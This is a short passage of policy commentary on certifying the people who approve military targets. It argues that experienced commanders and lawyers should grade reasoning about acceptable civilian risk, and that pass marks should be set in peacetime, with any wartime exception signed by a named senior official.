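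An answer key can record whether a vehicle was a launcher, but not whether the risk to the family next door was acceptable, so experienced commanders and lawyers would have to mark answers about acceptable risk by the reasoning given. Someone who fails should stop approving targets until they have retrained and passed. A force that is short of approvers in a war will be tempted to lower the pass mark, so it should set the mark in peacetime and require a named senior official to sign any exception.
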